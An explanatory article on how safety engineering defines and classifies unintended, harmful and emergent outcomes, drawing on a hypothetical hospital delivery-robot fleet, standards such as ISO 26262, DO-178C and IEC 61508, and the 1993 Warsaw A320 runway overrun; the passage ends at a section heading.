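# Unintended outcomes in engineering safety and in systems with variable or emergent behaviour

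## What do unintended, harmful and emergent outcomes mean?

In safety engineering, an unintended outcome is a result that a system's designers neither specified nor aimed at. It may be good, neutral or bad. Engineers have long treated such results as a safety problem even when nobody is harmed, because nobody has analysed or tested behaviour outside the design. If a lift door opens a second early for no known reason, the people who maintain the lift cannot tell what else it might do. This approach suits a machine with a short list of functions, but it works less well for one built to vary, adjust to its surroundings or go on learning after delivery. It is hardest to apply to a group of machines whose joint behaviour nobody specified.

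Some of the disagreement about such systems arises because people use "unintended" as though it meant "harmful", and "emergent" for almost anything that surprises them. An imaginary fleet of hospital delivery robots helps to distinguish these terms. The robots carry medicines, specimens and supplies, and share corridors and lifts with staff and patients. The fleet learns its own routes and changes them whenever it finds a quicker one. The setting is real, and Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated delivery robots using 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg.

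### From harm to the safety case

Harm is injury, damage or another loss that the people responsible for a system have agreed to prevent. They need to agree because lists of harms differ and tend to grow. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, limits harm to damage to people's health, property or the environment. Habli and McDermid's *AI Safety* (2024) describes how safety engineers first worried mainly about death, injury and broken equipment, then added stress and trauma, and later ecological damage. Artificial intelligence has brought pressure to add discrimination and the erosion of public trust. Habli and McDermid would keep physical, psychological and environmental harm at the centre and treat most of the others as causes that contribute to it.

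A hazard is a state or condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A robot parked across a fire exit is a hazard the whole time it is there, but it does harm only if there is a fire. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives nearly the same definition, describing a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss only when combined with particular environmental conditions. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction for AI, using "incidents" for actual harm and "hazards" for potential danger.

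A failure is the loss of a required function, or behaviour that departs from what was specified. A robot whose motor dies in its charging bay has failed but endangers nobody, while a robot in working order can still block an exit. This is one reason assessors start from hazards, rather than accidents or failures, when they judge risk. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) also takes this approach.

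Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. A safe product can therefore still contain hazards. ISO/IEC also advises writers to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

Engineers use these terms in safety assessments and safety cases. A safety assessment systematically identifies hazards, their severity and the measures that control them. For the robots, assessors might list "robot stationary in front of an exit", rate how bad that could be, and record a control such as a zone on the map where no robot may stop. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for the robots would need to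 show that the no-stopping zone works and that the assessors looked properly for other hazards.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They insist that the safety argument should begin with development and continue until the system leaves service. In their view, aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence.

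### Unintended, unforeseen, unwanted, harmful

An outcome is unintended if it is not what the designers specified or aimed at, and unforeseen if they did not expect it. It is unwanted if it goes against somebody's preferences, and harmful if it involves a loss that the people responsible have agreed to prevent.

Many unintended outcomes are foreseen. A hospital that buys delivery robots knows that they will sometimes hold a lift that a porter needs, but it does not intend the delay. Standards writers call a related case "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. A child climbing onto a slow-moving robot is a likely example. ISO/IEC tell drafters of standards to consider such use, so a supplier cannot dismiss the child's fall by pointing to the intended use in the manual.

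In a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, the sociologist Robert K. Merton pointed out that unforeseen consequences need not be undesirable. He deliberately chose "unanticipated" over "unintended" because people often expect side effects that they do not aim for. Merton and other writers later stopped distinguishing between the two words, which made it harder to discuss side effects that someone foresaw and accepted.

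Whether an outcome is unwanted depends on whom you ask. Kush Varshney, then a researcher at IBM, gives the example of a system that decides on loans. The applicant wants approval regardless of ability to repay, the lender wants to approve only applicants who are likely to repay, and society wants fair treatment of protected groups. The same decision can be welcome to the applicant but unwelcome to the lender and society.

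Even an outcome that everybody dislikes may be too trivial to count as harm. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, builds this into a definition of safety meant to work in any field. A system produces outcomes, some of them undesired, and each has a cost. An undesired outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is then the expected cost of harm, which for a list of separate outcomes comes to:

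risk = the sum, over outcomes whose cost exceeds the threshold, of probability × cost

Suppose a late lunch tray causes one unit of harm and the fleet delivers 200 late trays a month. A blocked exit during a fire causes 100,000 units and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any month. Without a threshold, the trays contribute 200 units to the expected monthly total and the exit contributes 0.1, so a manager trying to reduce the total would focus on the late trays. With a threshold of 50 units per outcome, the trays are excluded and the blocked exit accounts for all of the risk.

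The one-in-a-million figure depends on knowing how often robots stop by the exit. Perhaps nobody knows this for a fleet that keeps changing its routes. Varshney calls this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that people could in principle obtain, though it may be impractical to gather. On this definition, safety means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events.

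The second half of the definition is the best defence of the old rule about unintended behaviour. A harmless surprise is still evidence of a gap in the designers' knowledge, and the next surprise from the same gap may be worse. But the definition also counts against the strictest form of the rule, because once engineers understand an unintended outcome and know that it does little harm, safety engineering has little left to reduce.

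Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and people can disagree about where to set it. Feakins and colleagues discuss a proposal for advanced AI that defines catastrophic harm as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal, which safety engineers already recognise as a hazard, would become a hazardous event only when the damage reached that scale, and who would decide.

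### Intent to harm

Intent also separates safety from security. Habli and McDermid explain that safety engineers have traditionally dealt with accidental harm, which arises from errors, and security engineers with harm that somebody causes on purpose. Each group developed its own methods. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, while security engineers draw attack trees, which show the ways an attacker could reach a goal.

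An outcome is "unintended" in the sense used so far if the designers did not mean it, whereas the line between safety and security depends on whether anybody meant harm. If an intruder alters the fleet's map so that robots gather at the fire exit, the outcome is still unintended by the designers, even though the intruder meant it to happen. The hazard and the danger to the patients behind the door are the same as before.

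Habli and McDermid accept the distinction but consider it counterproductive to stop there. For example, an attacker can put small stickers on a stop sign that lead an autonomous car to misread it and collide with another vehicle. Definitions of safety in AI now differ on whether they include malicious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either malicious misuse or malfunction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) keeps the older division and defines AI safety as the avoidance of "unintended harmful outcomes".

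### Systems that vary, adapt, interact and learn

Variability means that a system behaves differently from one occasion to the next under similar conditions. The same robot on the same route may take four minutes one day and six the next because of small differences in how it steers around people. Its designers cannot specify one correct journey time, so they have to specify a range, and whether a journey time counts as unintended depends on the limits they set.

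An adaptive system changes its own behaviour in response to its surroundings or its own condition, and it can do this without learning. The controller that Siwek and Świetlicka tested decides whether a robot or a human porter should take each request. It checks, among other things, which staff are free, how much time remains before the deadline, how busy the lifts are and how many robots are in reserve. The rules are fixed, and the same request in the same state always produces the same assignment. Engineers can trace every decision back to a rule, but they cannot easily picture every combination of conditions beforehand. They therefore intend the rule without having considered each of its results.

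Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of a system's parts and is not built into any one of them. In the hospital simulation, for example, adding two robots under this controller raised the share of late or incomplete requests by 0.37 percentage points compared with a human roster, and urgent lateness by 0.82 points. The robots needed people to load them, receive their deliveries and help with cleaning, and they shared lifts with everybody else, so lateness could rise without any robot breaking down. An engineer who inspected one robot at a time would have found nothing to correct. Siwek and Świetlicka observe that extra robots can move a queue without removing its cause. The increases are small and depend on assumed staffing and deadlines.

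AI researchers use "emergent" in a different sense from engineers when they speak of "emergent capabilities". Bengio and colleagues use the term for abilities of a model that arise unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict. Emergent behaviour in the engineering sense need not be unexpected. For example, a traffic jam emerges from the interaction of many cars, even when commuters can predict it.

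Learning in operation is a change in a system's learned parameters after it has entered service. Many products contain learned components that no longer change. If a manufacturer trains a robot's vision software and freezes it before installation, engineers can test the same software that the hospital will use. The route-learning fleet is harder to test, because a test in March covers routes that the robots may have abandoned by May. Such a fleet also has the other properties, since its journey times vary, it adapts when a corridor is blocked, and its queues emerge from the movements of many robots.

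### Intention and harm in one table

Intention and harm are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The table's rows cover the robots' behaviour and its columns cover what follows from it. "Harmful" must include creating a hazard, because otherwise a blocked fire exit would count as harmless until a fire broke out.

| | Harmless | Harmful (causes harm or creates a hazard) |
|---|---|---|
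| **Intended behaviour** | A robot follows its planned route and delivers a specimen on time. | A robot makes the emergency stop that its designers specified, and a porter's trolley hits it from behind. |
| **Unintended behaviour** | The robots find a shortcut through an empty service corridor and arrive sooner. | The robots find a shortcut that leaves them queuing across a fire exit. |

The designers intended the emergency stop, and the robot carried it out correctly, but nobody intended the collision. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, describe a related weakness in robots that rely on a single fallback manoeuvre. If conditions change, that manoeuvre may break a safety constraint even when a different one would have respected it. Their controller predicts where several fallback manoeuvres would lead and chooses among those that stay within the constraints.

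Definitions that combine intention and harm work badly for this case. The phrase "unintended harmful outcomes" covers the collision if "unintended" describes the outcome, but not if it describes the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as intended. A robot that makes a specified stop has arguably not malfunctioned, and nobody has misused it maliciously, so on a literal reading their definition of safety excludes the collision, which is presumably not what they want.

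A rule against all unintended outcomes would have the same effect as a rule against all harmful ones in the cases of the punctual delivery and the blocked exit, but not in those of the emergency stop and the harmless shortcut. The shortcut could also become harmful if the hospital opened a ward at the end of the empty corridor. Judging it harmless at all requires knowing where the exits are and which corridors staff would use in an evacuation, and a record of faster deliveries doesn't include that information.

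## How do established safety standards classify unintended outcomes?

Engineers who follow a safety standard usually look first for behaviour that departs from what the designers intended, then assess whether it could hurt anybody. The standards differ mainly in what they require when a departure is harmless. Under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers can exclude it from the safety work. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers generally still have to explain or remove it. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic protection systems, puts it in a separate category, partly because manufacturers used to benefit from harmless failures.

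### HAZOP and departures from design intent

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured search for ways a system could depart from its design intent. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a guide to it, IEC 61882, whose second edition dates from 2016. A team divides the system into parts and writes down what each part should do. It then combines each feature of that intent with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and asks what each combination would mean in practice.

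Suppose the design intent for one of the hospital robots is to carry one patient's blood specimen to the laboratory within 20 minutes. Part of the team's worksheet might look like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The robot never leaves the ward. | Treatment starts late. |
| More | It carries two patients' specimens in one compartment. | A technician mixes them up. |
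| As well as | It delivers the specimen but wedges a fire door open on the way. | Smoke could spread in a fire. |
| Part of | It delivers the specimen without the request form. | The laboratory has to phone the ward. |
| Early | It arrives after five minutes. | None that the team can find. |

For each deviation with a plausible cause, the team considers the consequences, checks the existing safeguards and decides whether anyone needs to act. All five deviations in the table are unintended, but only some are dangerous. The missing form is the kind of problem that "operability" in the method's name refers to, and the early arrival needs no action.

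The order matters because the team found the fire door by asking what else a robot might do while making a successful delivery. It would probably not have thought of the door by listing accidents. Guidance that starts closer to harm can narrow the search too soon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* tells analysts to examine failures that may give rise to credible hazards, but also to include indirect effects, such as electromagnetic interference from a failed component. An analyst who asked only whether the component was needed would miss the interference.

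A HAZOP requires a defined design intent because it looks for departures from that intent. The guide word "as well as", for example, covers anything a system does in addition to what was intended. A team can work through it in an afternoon for a robot on a fixed route. But a robot that chooses its own routes might do other things on the way with no obvious limit to their number, so the team has to decide where to stop.

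### Unintended behaviour in road vehicles

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent. An item is a vehicle system, such as the power steering. The definition does not require harm, so a steering motor that turns the wheel by itself and a reading lamp that flickers both count as malfunctioning.

Engineers separate them in the next step. They imagine each malfunction in particular driving situations and rate three things:

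- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often a vehicle is in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, which sets how demanding the development work must be. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same level as the table in the standard. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

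Engineers cannot call an unintended behaviour harmless without saying where and when it happens. Unintended steering on a motorway might score S3, E4 and C3, a total of 10, which gives level D. A lamp that flickers in a parked car scores S0 and needs no safety level, although the manufacturer may still want to fix it. If the same lamp comes on at full brightness while somebody is driving on an unlit road, it could dazzle the driver. Engineers might rate that S3, E3 and C1, a total of 7, which gives level A.

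ISO 26262 also defines harm more narrowly than the definition introduced earlier, as physical injury or damage to people's health. Scraping a fence with a car without hurting anybody can therefore be rated severity class S0. The standard limits hazards to those where the harm would come from malfunctioning behaviour. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as designed.

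This standard goes further than the others discussed here in separating "unintended" from "harmful". However, its method assumes that engineers can identify the malfunctions and situations beforehand, because they cannot assign S0 to something they have not anticipated.

### Code that no requirement explains

DO-178C has strict rules on unexplained software behaviour. RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards, published it in 2011. Developers must trace each piece of source code back to a requirement and write their tests from the requirements instead of the code. They then measure which parts of the code those tests have run.

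If some code never runs during testing, the developers have to find out why. The tests may have missed part of a requirement, or somebody may have forgotten to write the requirement down. The code may also be deliberately switched off, for example because it serves another version of the aircraft. If none of these explanations applies, the code is extraneous. A typical example is a routine left over from an earlier product after its requirement was deleted. The developers are expected to remove the routine and check whether the removal affects anything else. They don't first have to show that it could endanger the aircraft.

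The thoroughness of the search for unintended code still depends on how much harm the software could cause. Before the software work begins, safety assessors assign a level based on the worst outcome that incorrect behaviour could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). At level C, tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's result. Level D has no such coverage requirement, and level E software falls outside the standard's objectives. An unexplained routine must therefore be removed from flight-control software, but it can remain in a level E cabin entertainment system because the standard doesn't require anyone to look for it.

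DO-178C also provides a way to assess unrequested behaviour. Programmers often have to make choices that no higher-level requirement covers, such as how often to read a sensor. The standard calls the resulting rules derived requirements, and developers must pass them to the safety assessors. Unrequested behaviour is acceptable once it has a written requirement and someone has considered its effect on safety. The Overarching Properties, an alternative set of criteria for approving aviation products, go further by accepting some unrequired behaviour if it has no unacceptable impact.

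Tracing works less well when behaviour does not depend on which lines of code run. A trained neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a handful of tests may execute all its code. Full coverage then gives very little evidence about unintended behaviour, because the network's response to an unfamiliar input depends on millions of learned numbers, none of which traces to an individual requirement.

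### Dangerous, safe and no-effect failures

IEC 61508 applies to electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as a sensor, controller and valve that shut down a reactor when the pressure rises too high. It classifies a failure by what it does to the safety function. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the four classes:

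- A dangerous failure prevents or impedes the safety action.
- A safe failure sets off the safety action when there is no need for it.
- A no-effect failure does not affect how the safety function works.
- A no-part failure happens in a component that has no role in the safety function.

Failures are classed as dangerous or safe by their effect on the system's safety action, whether or not they cause harm. If the safety action is to close a valve, a valve that will not close is a dangerous failure, even if the pressure stays normal for years and nobody is hurt. The same fault is a safe failure in a system whose safety action is to open the valve. A safe failure can still cause harm. Lundteigen notes that an unnecessary shutdown costs money, and some engineers argue that stopping and restarting a large plant brings its own risks.

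A book chapter from RVS, a German research group, criticises the vocabulary of IEC 61508. When a car hits a bicycle, most people would call the collision an accident and then look for its causes. The standard offers only the term "hazardous event", and it gives no guidance on how close to the harm an event must be to count as one.

Engineers use the failure classes to calculate the safe failure fraction. The dangerous failures first have to be divided into those that the equipment's own checks detect and those that stay hidden. A detected failure counts in the product's favour because operators can repair it, or the system can shut down, before anybody needs the protection. The formula is:

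safe failure fraction = (safe + detected dangerous) ÷ (safe + detected dangerous + undetected dangerous)

If a device has 400 safe failures, 450 detected dangerous failures and 50 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, its safe failure fraction is 94.4%, because the safe and detected dangerous failures make up 850 of the 900.

The fraction affects how much redundancy the system needs. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. According to the tables in Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a complex device with a fraction between 90% and 99% can work alone in a function up to SIL 2, but needs a second device alongside it for SIL 3. The 50 undetected dangerous failures amount to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which falls in the SIL 3 range for a function in frequent use, but the fraction limits the single device to SIL 2. Lundteigen calls such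 limits "brake pads", because manufacturers' failure rates can be too optimistic.

Harmless failures could inflate the result of this calculation. Under the 1998 edition, a failure counted as safe if it did not have the potential to disable the protection, and exida's *Safe failure*, a glossary entry from a certification company, still gives a definition of this kind. Suppose another device has 400 safe, 350 detected dangerous and 150 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. Its fraction is 750 ÷ 900, or 83.3%, which would limit a complex device working alone to SIL 1. If the manufacturer adds circuits unrelated to the protection, and these contribute 900 harmless failures, the fraction rises to 1,650 ÷ 1,800, or 91.7%. The device now qualifies for SIL 2 by this measure, although it has as many undetected dangerous failures as before.

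The 2010 edition introduced the no-effect and no-part classes to close this loophole. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, an engineer's blog post from the chip maker, explains that a failure is now safe only if it makes the system go to its safe state or makes that more likely. Harmless failures therefore have to stay out of both halves of the calculation. The first device shows why, if it also has 100 no-effect failures per billion hours:

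| Treatment of the 100 no-effect failures | Calculation | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 950 ÷ 1,000 | 95.0% |
| Leave them out | 850 ÷ 900 | 94.4% |
| Include them only in the total | 850 ÷ 1,000 | 85.0% |

The entry for *safe failure fraction* in IEC's data dictionary refers to the "total average failure rate of the subsystem". Someone who took that literally could arrive at the result in the bottom row, where harmless failures would move the device into a lower band. Analog Devices divides only by safe and dangerous failures, which fits the purpose of the new classes much better. Lundteigen's version is stricter still, since it also omits safe failures that the equipment detects. If the equipment detected 100 of the device's 400 safe failures, the fraction would be 750 ÷ 800, or 93.8%.

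Engineers still have trouble deciding which faults have no effect. In an example from Analog Devices, a fault makes a toxic-gas sensor with a stated accuracy of plus or minus 2% read 1% too low. The reading is still within the stated accuracy, so one could call the fault harmless, but it makes the alarm slightly less likely to sound in time, which fits the definition of a dangerous failure. A broken self-test is also hard to classify, because the protection works as well as before but the next fault may go unnoticed. Analog Devices would put this in the no-effect class, while exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010) proposes a separate category, "annunciation failure".

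A failure can also change class when a product moves between industries. ISO 26262 has no class for failures with no effect, so automotive engineers typically count them as safe, according to Analog Devices. A supplier that sells the same chip for cars and for chemical plants may need a separate analysis for each use.

Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, questioned whether rules based on this fraction have their intended effect. One weakness is that the fraction does not show how often a device fails. A device with 40 safe, 45 detected dangerous and 5 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours also has a fraction of 94.4%, although it fails dangerously a tenth as often as the first device. Engineers therefore have to calculate the dangerous failure rate as well.

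The 2010 edition is still in force but will probably be replaced soon. Voting on the final text of one part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition will clarify how the standard applies to artificial intelligence.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators separate unintended outcomes by severity and allow the less serious ones to happen more often. By convention, a major failure condition may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Harper (2000), in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, reconstructs the last figure from guidance by the Joint Aviation Authorities, then the European regulators' joint body. The argument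 has three steps:

1. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of these accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. A new aircraft type might have about 100 system failure conditions that could cause such an accident. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

The target is based on past accident rates and a rough guess at the number of failure conditions. If every condition meets it, the new type should be no more dangerous than the aircraft already in service. With 1,000 conditions instead of 100, however, meeting the target for each one would still allow 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour from system failures alone, the same rate as the original estimate for all causes together. Engineers therefore need at least a rough count of the conditions before they can divide the acceptable accident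 rate among them. The target allows each condition to occur once per billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm it by flying one aircraft.

A draft of the new edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2025) uses a similar number, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, as the lowest rate that anyone may claim for a single safety system in continuous use. The number is based on the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve, not on accident statistics.

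Harper, then a doctoral researcher in robotics, objects that the second step of the aviation argument assumes pilots deal with the surroundings and systems only carry out their commands. Under that assumption, it makes sense to separate the 10% of accidents from the rest, which came from human error, severe weather and other causes. The separation makes less sense once an automatic system decides for itself how to respond to the weather or other aircraft, because it can then make mistakes that pilots and controllers used to make.

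If such a system took over tasks that accounted for half of the non-system accidents and performed them exactly as well as people had, system failures would cause 55% of all accidents instead of 10%, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is more than five times the old allowance, although flying would be no more dangerous than before. Regulators might have good reasons to demand better performance from a machine, but they would need a different argument from the original one.

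Harper also doubts that anybody could show a rate of 10⁻⁹ for autonomous behaviour, because a system's surroundings can push it into danger even after it makes a reasonable decision. His example is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993. In his account, which relies partly on memory, air traffic control gave the crew the wrong wind information and the aircraft landed too fast. Its weight did not settle evenly on the wheels, so the automatic system delayed the brakes and the spoilers, the wing panels that help slow the aircraft. Harper thinks the system was right to wait, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway, although some people suspected a design flaw.

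If Harper is right, improving the system's internal reliability helps only up to a point. He suggests that it may not be worth reducing the rate of internal failures below about a tenth of the rate of failures caused by the surroundings. For example, if unusual conditions caused a system to fail once in 10 million hours, it would make sense to reduce internal failures to about once in 100 million hours, but no further. No improvement in internal reliability would let that system meet the billion-hour target.

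### The case for the strict rule

The strict rule treats behaviour outside the specification as unsafe until somebody has assessed it, even if nobody believes it is harmful. When the hospital robots find a new shortcut, the assessors can't yet calculate its risk. It would be a mistake to record the risk as zero just because they have no figure, so under the rule they treat the shortcut as unsafe until they have assessed it.

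More operating experience does not always show how likely a failure is. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will wear out by watching many valves, but a software mistake produces the same wrong result every time certain conditions occur, and never otherwise. The IEC draft states that the probability of such systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. For example, a programming error might overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory. For two years it changes only the brightness of a display. After an update rearranges the memory, the same error changes a speed limit. The two years of operation gave evidence only about the error's effect on the display, but an engineer who had traced the error when the display first flickered would have prevented the second problem.

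The rule also determines who has to investigate a behaviour. If developers could keep any behaviour that had not yet hurt anybody, they would have little reason to investigate it, and assessors would have to prove it was dangerous. The old safe failure fraction shows how this can go wrong even when manufacturers do the arithmetic honestly, because they could improve a product's score by adding parts whose failures did not matter.

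IEC 61508 already contains a milder form of the rule. It treats a device as simple only if engineers know all the ways it can fail, can predict how it will behave when it fails and have enough failure data. Any other device is complex. In Lundteigen's tables, a simple device with a safe failure fraction of 94.4% can be used alone up to SIL 3, while a complex one can be used alone only up to SIL 2. Below 60%, a complex device cannot be used alone. The limits are stricter for complex devices because engineers know less about them, even if they have never failed.

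The standard is stricter about AI. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit it, because training data leaves the specification vague, reviewers can't check a trained model as they would check ordinary code, and the system may behave unexpectedly just when people depend on it. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* describes less absolute wording, with no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at higher levels. Lundteigen explains that engineers who use a "not recommended" technique should justify their choice, so "does not permit" seems too strong a description of the text, though perhaps not of what certifiers would accept.

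The bluntest advice in favour of the strict rule comes from a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list in autumn 2000, which Harper recorded. Ken Frith began it by asking how anybody could provide assurance for a system that can "change itself during a continuous learning process". Drawing on the replies, Harper advised engineers whose customers wanted AI in a safety-critical system straight away to try first to redesign the system without it. If the customer refuses, they should isolate the AI or add interlocks made from conventional components, based on an ordinary hazard analysis. If that is impossible too, they should leave the project.

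Peter Ladkin, another participant, gave a professional reason for leaving. He read the British Computer Society's code of practice as requiring engineers to tell a customer when a request is beyond the state of the art. Harper meant the advice for systems that people were building in October 2000. He was developing methods for robots whose behaviour emerges from many simple parts, and expected such systems to enter service perhaps ten or more years later.

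Engineers who follow the advice to isolate the AI don't have to predict everything it might do, provided that the conventional parts can stop it from causing harm. Mike Ellims argued in the same discussion that embedded AI software does not create a hazard by itself, and that engineers should judge its effects on the whole system. For the hospital fleet, a separate device that cuts a robot's power might keep it away from an operating theatre, whichever route it has learned. But the device could make the fire-exit problem worse by stopping the robot in front of the door, so engineers would still have to analyse what happens after the power goes off.

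The strict rule can also penalise safer designs if applied without judgement. An Analog Devices blog describes a chip that fails dangerously if its only ground connection breaks. If an engineer adds a second connection, the protection is lost only when both break. Read literally, however, the 2010 definitions count a break in either connection as dangerous because it makes correct operation less likely. This doubles the apparent rate of dangerous failures and lowers the safe failure fraction. The blog's author warns that always choosing the least favourable interpretation might make protection too expensive, so that fewer people install it.

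Safety engineers have relaxed the rule before. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers objected that software was harder to understand than relays and could hide faults for years. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998, and such controllers now run protection systems around the world. Engineers accepted them but restricted how people may program them. In one ABB controller, for example, programmers who write safety functions in a text-based language may not use loops.

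## Can a system cause harm while working as intended?

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. One pilot and one passenger died. Nothing in the braking systems had broken, and they followed their specification throughout. The strict rule about unintended behaviour gives little protection against an accident like this, because engineers who apply it look for departures from the design.

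The tower had reported a 13-knot wind, mostly from ahead, and the crew of an aircraft that had just landed warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind. But a weather front was crossing the airport, and by touchdown the wind was blowing from behind at about 18 knots, well over the 10-knot limit. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left ones came down nine seconds later, with only 1,275 metres of runway left.

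### Why the A320 did not brake

The A320 had three means of slowing down on the runway, and each worked only under certain conditions:

- The ground spoilers extended if at least 6,300 kg pressed on the shock absorber of each main landing-gear leg, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, opened only if both shock absorbers were carrying that load.
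- The wheel brakes worked once the wheels on both legs had reached 80% of a reference speed that the computer calculated.

Thrust reversers are dangerous in the air, and the conditions stopped pilots from opening them there by mistake. The crew could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explained why the aircraft failed to meet the conditions for extending its spoilers. When the nose wheel came down at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still supporting about 49.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes. Only 9.3 tonnes rested on the wheels, while the two shock absorbers needed about 12.6 between them. The tyres were also sliding on a film of water (aquaplaning), so the wheels did not spin up. The spoilers would have removed the lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, but they could not extend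 until the wheels were carrying enough weight.

Harper's defence of the design, described earlier, assumed that the wheel brakes would not engage until the weight had settled evenly, but they depended on wheel speed. The danger of uneven braking is also a poor reason to hold back the spoilers, which would have put more weight on the wheels. He has a better point about the alternative of taking off again and making a second attempt. The Main Commission agreed that abandoning the landing was justified and still possible. Harper also blamed the wind information. The commission found that the tower's data were out of date, but also that the crew did not react to a cockpit display that showed the tailwind.

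The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes and that the manual had too little information about landing distances at higher speeds. It recommended that Airbus investigate an emergency override that would let pilots use the spoilers and reversers regardless of sensor readings.

Leyman had once been responsible for landing-gear engineering on the A320 at British Aerospace, according to the University of Bielefeld, so he was not a complete outsider. He calculated how much runway the aircraft would have needed if one thing had been different and the rest had stayed the same:

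| Change | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Tailwind of 10 knots | 2,955 m |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 m |
| No delay in the brakes and spoilers | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed 20 knots above normal instead of 29 | 2,700 m |

Either of the last two changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, but only just. The effects also interact. If the pilots had kept within Lufthansa's limits for both speed and tailwind and landed with the wings level, both shock absorbers would have compressed straight away, and Leyman estimates that the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres. He saw no point in trying to isolate one cause, but he criticised the logic for its narrow margin. It worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, only 3 knots more than Lufthansa's manual allowed, in winds that might reach 30 knots.

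Höhl and Ladkin (1997) counted something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. Working backwards from the crash, they arrived at 16 starting points, some of them tentative. One was the braking logic, and two others were the runway surface and the earth bank, which the airport authority had built for radio equipment. The commission had mentioned both but had not listed them among the causes. Without the bank, the overrun might have killed nobody, although the braking systems would have behaved the same way.

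In *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, the software safety specialist Tim Kelly uses the accident to show that correct software can be unsafe. The original requirement, not to deploy the braking devices unless the aircraft was on the ground, was sensible. Engineers then had to define "on the ground" by loads and wheel speeds, and at Warsaw the aircraft did not meet that definition when it landed. Kelly describes the result as correct to the specification but a failure "against intent".

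This makes the accident harder to place in the earlier table of intention and harm. The designers intended the braking systems to stay locked if we judge intention by the specification, but not if we judge it by the designers' purpose, since nobody wanted an aircraft to run down a runway at 170 knots without brakes. Judging by purpose is closer to common sense, but it gives engineers little to test against, because the specification was their attempt to write the purpose down.

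### Hazards without a malfunction

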